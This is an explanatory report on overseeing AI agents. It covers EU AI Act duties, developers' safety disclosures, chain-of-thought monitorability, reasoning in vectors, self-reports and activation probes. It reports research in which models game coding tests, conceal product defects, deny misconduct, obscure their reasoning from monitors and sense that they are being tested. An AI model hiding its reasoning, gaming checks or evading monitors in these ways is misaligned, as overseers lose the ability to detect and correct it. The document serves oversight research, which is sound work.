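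Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) quotes the requirement that oversight measures be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". So the Act calls for more oversight of more autonomous systems, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action.

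Organisations that use high-risk systems have duties of their own under Article 26. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) summarise these duties in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*: organisations must follow the supplier's instructions, appoint competent overseers, maintain the quality of their input data, monitor the system, keep its logs, and suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk.

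These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. The invoice agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, because paying suppliers isn't one of the listed uses, but an agent that screened job applicants generally would.

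### Can anyone oversee an agent in the way the law expects?

Kyrychenko and colleagues describe a legal paradox in which the systems that seem hardest to oversee are the ones most likely to need oversight. They quote a concern that human oversight "may be fundamentally incompatible" with agents, because designers build them to act independently. They also note that regulators may consider a system's autonomy when deciding whether it is high-risk.

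Reed and colleagues give more specific reasons for concern. Regulators have mostly relied on reviewing what a company did and asking it to explain any failures, but an agent's behaviour is hard to predict, reproduce and explain, so studying one failure may not help predict the next. Knowledge is also split between the developer, who knows the model's weaknesses, and the customer, who knows how it will be used. A company that monitors carefully can also produce evidence against itself, while one that barely monitors can claim it didn't know.

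The best reply distinguishes direction from oversight. In Zhu and colleagues' division of work, the AI system carries out the task while people keep the power to verify the result, steer the system or take over. The wording of Article 14 is compatible with this division. Reed and colleagues also leave open the possibility of oversight. They want technical limits on what an agent can do, access to its logs while it is running and authority to suspend it, and they expect that much of the supervision will have to be automated. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, likewise treat oversight as several practices (auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering) and argue that agents need more than a human in the loop.

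This reply works if people have time to act and can tell good results from bad ones. The invoice agent meets both conditions if the company holds payments until the morning and shows recent changes to account numbers. An agent that exchanges binding offers with other agents every few seconds doesn't meet the first, because nobody could step in before a deal was final. The company could still set limits beforehand, but those alone probably wouldn't count as effective oversight under Article 14.

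Where the conflict is real, it doesn't by itself justify relaxing the law. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not sacrifice scrutiny to gain capability. On that view, a company that can't oversee its agent effectively should give it less autonomy.

### What developers disclose

A company can use these designs only if its agent supports them, and the company often can't tell from public documents whether it does. The latest AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, covers 30 products as of the end of 2025. The table compares the products' usual autonomy, on the scale from 1 (operator) to 5 (observer), with the share of eight safety topics on which the researchers found no public information.

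| Type of agent | Products | Usual level of autonomy | Safety entries with no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1–3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4–5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 3–5 once running | 69 of 104 (66%) |

The least autonomous group has the fewest gaps, but gaps don't increase steadily with autonomy, since browser agents are the most autonomous and have fewer gaps than business agents. The type of company may explain the gaps better than autonomy does. Large AI developers publish the most about safety, and they make several of the chat assistants. Claude Code, the only product with information on all eight topics, is in the chat group even though it can work alone for long periods.

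AI agents can differ widely in how much they involve the user and in what safety information is available about them. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout, and OpenAI has published a safety report specifically on the agent. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, works on its own once a user gives it a task, and Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to it.

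The gaps don't prove that safeguards are missing, because the researchers read public material without testing the products. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. But customers who rely on that public material also lack the missing information.

Public information about everyday supervision is also incomplete. Ten of the products show detailed records of the agent's actions along with its reasoning, and another six show only summaries of the reasoning. Twenty document a way to pause or stop the agent, but four others that act autonomously do not. On some business platforms, customers can't stop one agent without stopping them all.

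Even full disclosure by the developer wouldn't tell customers everything they need to know. HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, requires approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. HubSpot can't foresee everything customers will use the model for, and because HubSpot selects the model automatically, customers can't inspect how it behaves. A company that built its invoice agent on such a platform would have to test its own settings, for example by sending the agent a harmless fake email about a new bank account and checking whether the payment stops.

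## Training and architecture that keep reasoning readable

A customer who sends an AI agent a fake email can see what the agent does, but perhaps not why. Whether the agent writes down its reasons for trusting the email depends largely on what the model's developer rewarded in training and how much of the model's reasoning the developer required to pass through text.

### Rewarding reasoning for how it looks

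Suppose a developer trains an invoice agent with a grader, a second model that scores each practice run. The rules require a phone call before any change of bank details. In 100 runs, the agent skips the call ten times, and in eight of those it writes in its reasoning that calling would take too long. A grader that can read the reasoning gives those eight runs lower scores. The agent could avoid the lower score by making the call or by leaving out the remark, and leaving it out may be easier to learn. If so, the grader soon has no such remarks to penalize, but the agent still skips the call in ten of every 100 runs.

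In 2025, Baker and other OpenAI researchers showed that training a model against a monitor of its chain of thought can leave its misbehaviour in place and make it harder to detect.

Later studies found similar losses under less direct pressure. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hadida and others in which training on outputs alone led a model to obscure its reasoning, even on tasks that were new to it. Haskins and others trained a customer-service model to conceal product defects, then gave it invented documents about a monitor that reads chains of thought. The model's reasoning became less open, although the documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning.

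OpenAI says it keeps the chain of thought away from automated graders, but this has proved difficult. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI found that some of its graders had access to the reasoning. This affected 1.5% of training trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of training episodes for three of its models.

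OpenAI concluded that the accident had probably done little harm. Access to the reasoning did not measurably change the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood mostly agreed, and its reviewer said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the models.

The remaining concern is what a model writes only very rarely. Suppose a model mentions a worrying goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers its score only in those. That is 15 in every million trajectories overall, far too few to change an average. But developers now train models on such a large scale that even this could teach a model to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer guessed there was a 3% chance that something like this had happened. When OpenAI deliberately graded reasoning in experiments,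 usually on more samples than the accident had affected, the properties it measured did not change substantially, though rare admissions might respond differently.

Redwood warns against focusing only on this kind of mistake. Developers also train models on text that earlier models wrote, which can pass on bad habits. Rewards for good-looking outputs can also affect the reasoning.

Hiding the reasoning from graders also has a drawback, because a grader that sees only the result can't distinguish careful work from a lucky guess. Redwood's review doesn't estimate how much this reduces performance on either long or short tasks.

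### Training for reasoning that people can follow

Developers can also reward a model for writing things that are easy to check. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), by Kirchner and other OpenAI researchers, tested this with school maths problems. A strong model wrote solutions, and a weaker model learned to judge them. Sometimes the strong model had to write correct solutions that the weaker one would accept, and sometimes it had to write convincing wrong ones. The correct solutions gradually became easier for people to check, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer. The researchers called this loss a legibility tax. The problems were short, so the experiment can't show how large the loss would be for an agent that works for hours.

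Kirchner's method shaped the solution that a user reads. Applying it to a chain of thought is riskier, because a checker that reads the reasoning puts the same kind of pressure on it as a grader. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) notes that researchers had proposed many training techniques for keeping reasoning readable but tested few. One technique is to reward a model whenever a monitor judges it correctly. MacDermott and others tried this, and Anwar and colleagues report that the gains were limited and inconsistent.

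Anwar and colleagues therefore left the monitor out. Their method rewards a model if its chain of thought carries information about what it does next. For each prompt *x*, the model writes several chains of thought *z*, each followed by an output *o*. The reward for the pair numbered *i* is

rᵢ = (1 / length of oᵢ) × log [ P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) / average over k of P(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ]

The fraction in square brackets compares the output's probability after its own chain of thought with its average probability across all the chains written for that prompt.

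Suppose the invoice agent writes four chains of thought about one invoice. In one, it writes that the account number is new, and it then holds the payment. The probability of holding is 0.8 after that chain and 0.2 after each of the others, an average of 0.35. The fraction is 0.8/0.35, or about 2.3, so the reward is positive. If all four chains had contained only a vague statement that the agent would follow company policy, holding would have been equally likely after each, so the fraction would have been 1 and the reward zero.

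A model could also earn this reward with a private code, such as writing "thorough" whenever it was about to hold a payment. To discourage this, the method penalises changes to the outputs that follow a given chain of thought. It also concentrates on the least informative chains, because average informativeness can rise without any improvement in the worst cases.

Anwar and colleagues first tested whether the method could repair reasoning they had deliberately made worse. They trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason more briefly, and its score for complete and clear reasoning on science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the reduction. In both cases, restoring some readability made the reasoning somewhat longer.

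The other two damaged models had learned to hide what they were doing. The coding model passed the tests it could see without solving the problem, and the customer-service model denied that products had defects.

| Model | Misbehaves, before and after | Monitor catches, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 86.3% → 26.6% | 1.4% → 37.4% |
| Customer service | 55.6% → 24.5% | 39.5% → 93.1% |

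For the coding model, false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. In 100 runs, undetected cheating would fall from about 85 cases to 17. Most of that improvement came from the model cheating less often, because the training had moved it towards reasoning that led to honest code. This is good for users, but the method partly replaces bad behaviour instead of revealing it. An investigator who wanted to know why the original model cheated couldn't rely on retraining it and reading the new reasoning.

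The benefit for undamaged models is less clear. On the science questions, the average chain of thought grew from 71 to 115 sentences under the looser of two settings, but the share of chains containing a passage that demonstrably affected the answer rose only from 41.9% to 45.5%, well within the margin of error. A company could pay for about 60% more text and learn little from it.

All these tests used models trained for the experiment, and the tasks involved questions, short programs and simulated customer conversations. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains would carry over to stronger agents, so the downside for an agent on a long task is unknown.

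### Text or vectors

These methods all depend on the model reasoning in text, but a developer can also let it pass along intermediate results as vectors, the lists of thousands of numbers it uses internally. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes text as a bottleneck, because a model has to compress a rich internal state into words and then decode them before it can continue.

A token can carry much less information than a vector. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 131,072, one token can carry at most 17 bits, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072. A vector of 8,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 128,000 bits, about 7,500 times as much. A model probably uses only part of that capacity, but it could still keep distinctions that a token would lose.

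The recurrent depth that OpenAI reportedly uses in Astra works this way on a small scale. Suppose a model has 100 layers and runs 40 of them twice before it writes a token. It then runs the equivalent of 140 layers in sequence, but the developer stores only 100. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that this is commercially appealing because a smaller, cheaper model can perform better. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, adds that many businesses were already complaining about the cost of the best models.

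Developers face the same choice for an agent's memory and for messages between agents. Suppose the agent that keeps supplier records tells the paying agent about a new account number. If the message is text, the manager can search for it, notice that it doesn't mention a phone call, and correct it. She can't read a vector, even if she stores a perfect copy, and neither can a monitoring program that reads text. The copy may also become useless when the developer updates the model, because the same numbers can mean something different in the new version.

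Taylor and colleagues noted that AI memories and messages were still in text in May 2026. Hashim quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as putting Astra's depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If that is right, Astra must still write down much of its reasoning on long problems.

The figure also suggests that looping layers is not the main reason Astra can solve hard maths problems silently. GPT-4 could do little without writing out its reasoning, and doubling its depth would hardly explain the difference between the two models. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that making an ordinary model larger would have the same effect. Alternatively, depth may be a poor measure of what a model can do silently, which would make Pachocki's figure less reassuring than it sounds.

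Several experts Kahn cites were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. If looping makes models cheaper, competitors have a reason to copy it and go further. The Information reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed the technique, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish news article that relays the report from TechCrunch. The article also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, warning that OpenAI could greatly increase the number of loops and eliminate readable reasoning.

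Public reporting could make such a race easier to notice. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that Pachocki was among the researchers who asked developers in 2025 to publish monitorability results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also send regulators a report on each model, with five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. If a model reasoned in vectors, those samples would not show how it reached its answers.

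To measure how much performance a model loses by keeping its reasoning in text, a developer would have to build two otherwise identical models, one with loops and one without, and compare them on jobs that last for hours. Without such a comparison, outsiders can't tell whether the loss is large or small. OpenAI has said it will publish more about Astra's design.

### Asking a model to report on itself

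An agent could also end each job by reporting anything it did that broke the rules, which researchers call a confession. Models already admit to some of their misconduct, and Taylor mentions these admissions as one way people catch it.

Training can easily teach a model to deny misconduct instead. Let *h* be the reward for a statement that the grader accepts as honest, *p* the penalty for what the model admits, and *d* the chance that the grader recognises a false denial. A model that has broken a rule scores *h* − *p* if it confesses and (1 − *d*) × *h* on average if it denies everything, so confessing scores better only if

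*p* < *d* × *h*

If *h* is 10 and the grader recognises one false denial in ten, denying scores better on average than confessing whenever *p*, the penalty for confessing, is above 1. A developer can avoid this by grading the statement separately, so that a confession never lowers the score for the job. Then *p* is zero, and honesty scores better on average as long as the grader has some chance of recognising a lie.

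When the grader can't check for misconduct, an honest statement scores no better than a false one. The developer has to hope that a model trained to confess to rule-breaking that graders can verify will also confess to violations they can't verify. Taylor and colleagues describe most training of this kind as early-stage, but many of the experts they interviewed thought that with enough work it could become a central part of oversight as written reasoning becomes less informative.

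Self-reports are also limited because even an honest model can report only what it recognises as wrong. Taylor and colleagues note that problems a model isn't aware of are usually much harder to find. An invoice agent that mistook the forged email for a genuine one would honestly report that it had updated a supplier's details, and the manager would see nothing unusual. If the agent knew that the rules required a phone call, it could confess to skipping the call, which would save the 9,400 euros if the manager read the confession in time.

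A confession of a few hundred words adds very little computation to a long job. The bigger uncertainty is whether it would be complete. An agent that skips a call at step 31 may have no record of this by step 600 if its software has shortened the history. A fair test would have to introduce violations early in long runs and count how many the agent reports at the end.

### Reading internal states

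When OpenAI released Astra, Pachocki told reporters that the company would need to monitor such models better. He mentioned extending the monitoring of written reasoning, getting models to write out more of their reasoning, and monitoring their activations, the numbers that make up their internal states (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

The simplest tool for monitoring activations is a linear probe. To build one, a developer collects internal states from many examples, some in which the model did something wrong and some in which it didn't, and looks for a weighted sum that separates the two groups:

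score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Each *h* is one number in the model's internal state, and each *w* is the weight the probe learns for it. The constant *b* shifts the total up or down. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the probe raises an alarm.

Probes take very little compute to run. A probe that reads 8,000 numbers needs 8,000 multiplications, while a large language model performs billions for every token. Reading text with another language model takes much more compute than running a probe. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers let it use tools, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges a "significant compute cost". TNW puts the cost of monitoring OpenAI's own systems at 20%, without specifying what it is 20% of.

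Taylor and colleagues found that developers had begun to use probes in some products. OpenAI's live monitoring also includes classifiers that read activations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

Anwar and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how well probes work. The researchers gave a small reasoning model harmful requests. Two language models predicted from the text of its unfinished reasoning whether the response would be unsafe, and a probe predicted this from the reasoning model's internal state at the same point. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe responses that a monitor recognises and the share of safe ones that it clears. Guessing would score 50%. Each pair of figures shows the results before and after the model's training for informative reasoning, in that order.

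| Set of requests | Better of the two text monitors | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

The probe did better than the text monitors every time, and training the model to write more informative reasoning also made its internal states easier to read. But even at its best score, the probe would produce many false alarms. Suppose it recognises 80% of unsafe responses and clears 80% of safe ones. On HarmBench, 19% of the retrained model's responses were unsafe, so in 1,000 responses the probe would catch 152 of the 190 unsafe ones and wrongly flag 162 of the 810 safe ones, which means more than half of its alarms would be false. In an agent's run of 600 harmless steps, the same error rate would produce about 120 false alarms. The probe would be more useful as a first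 stage that picks out steps for a monitor that uses more compute.

These figures come from a model answering single requests, and probes could be more or less accurate on agents that work for hours. A probe also detects only the kinds of behaviour in its training examples, so one trained on examples of stolen passwords wouldn't detect that an agent favours one supplier. And if a developer lowered a model's reward whenever a probe raised an alarm, the model might learn to misbehave in a way the probe couldn't detect, as models have done with monitors of their written reasoning.

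Newer methods try to read internal states without knowing in advance what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the Jacobian lens, which turns an internal state into a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to write, now or later. They make a small change to the state at one layer, calculate how it affects the model's final layer, and average the effect over many positions in 1,000 texts. This produces a table of numbers *J* for each layer. To read a state *h*, they calculate

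word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here norm rescales the result, W is the part of the model that turns its final state into a score for each word, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many texts identifies what the model is generally ready to output, whether or not it does so this time.

The words at the top of the list often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When one model read search results containing planted instructions, the lens showed that it had recognised them as an attack. For a model trained to write malicious code, the lens listed "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests it listed "fake" and "fictional", and when researchers removed those concepts from the model's internal state, the model behaved badly in ways the test had not revealed before. A monitor could therefore detect that a model suspected it was being tested, even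 if the model never wrote this down.

Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. It also covers a small part of the model's internal activity. With that part suppressed, the model could still write fluently and draw simple conclusions automatically, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The lens may therefore miss some of the same things as written reasoning, because an agent that accepts a forged email without much thought may leave little for either to reveal.

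The researchers also used the lens to test a new kind of training, in which a model learned to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model's behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" began to appear in its internal states. Removing those words from its internal states undid most of the improvement. This suggests that what a model would say about its work is partly connected to how it does the work, which is encouraging for training models to report on themselves.

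Applying the lens to one state takes fairly little compute, but an agent that processes a million tokens in a 60-layer model produces 60 million states, each with its own list of words. Another program would have to search the lists, and the developer would need to know how often a word like "secretly" comes up during innocent work. Taylor and colleagues consider the more advanced methods useful for experimental audits but not yet ready for broad use where safety depends on them.

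A company that rents its model usually can't use these methods itself, because the developer doesn't give customers access to the internal states. The accounts manager would have to rely on the developer to run the probes and tell her when one flagged her agent.
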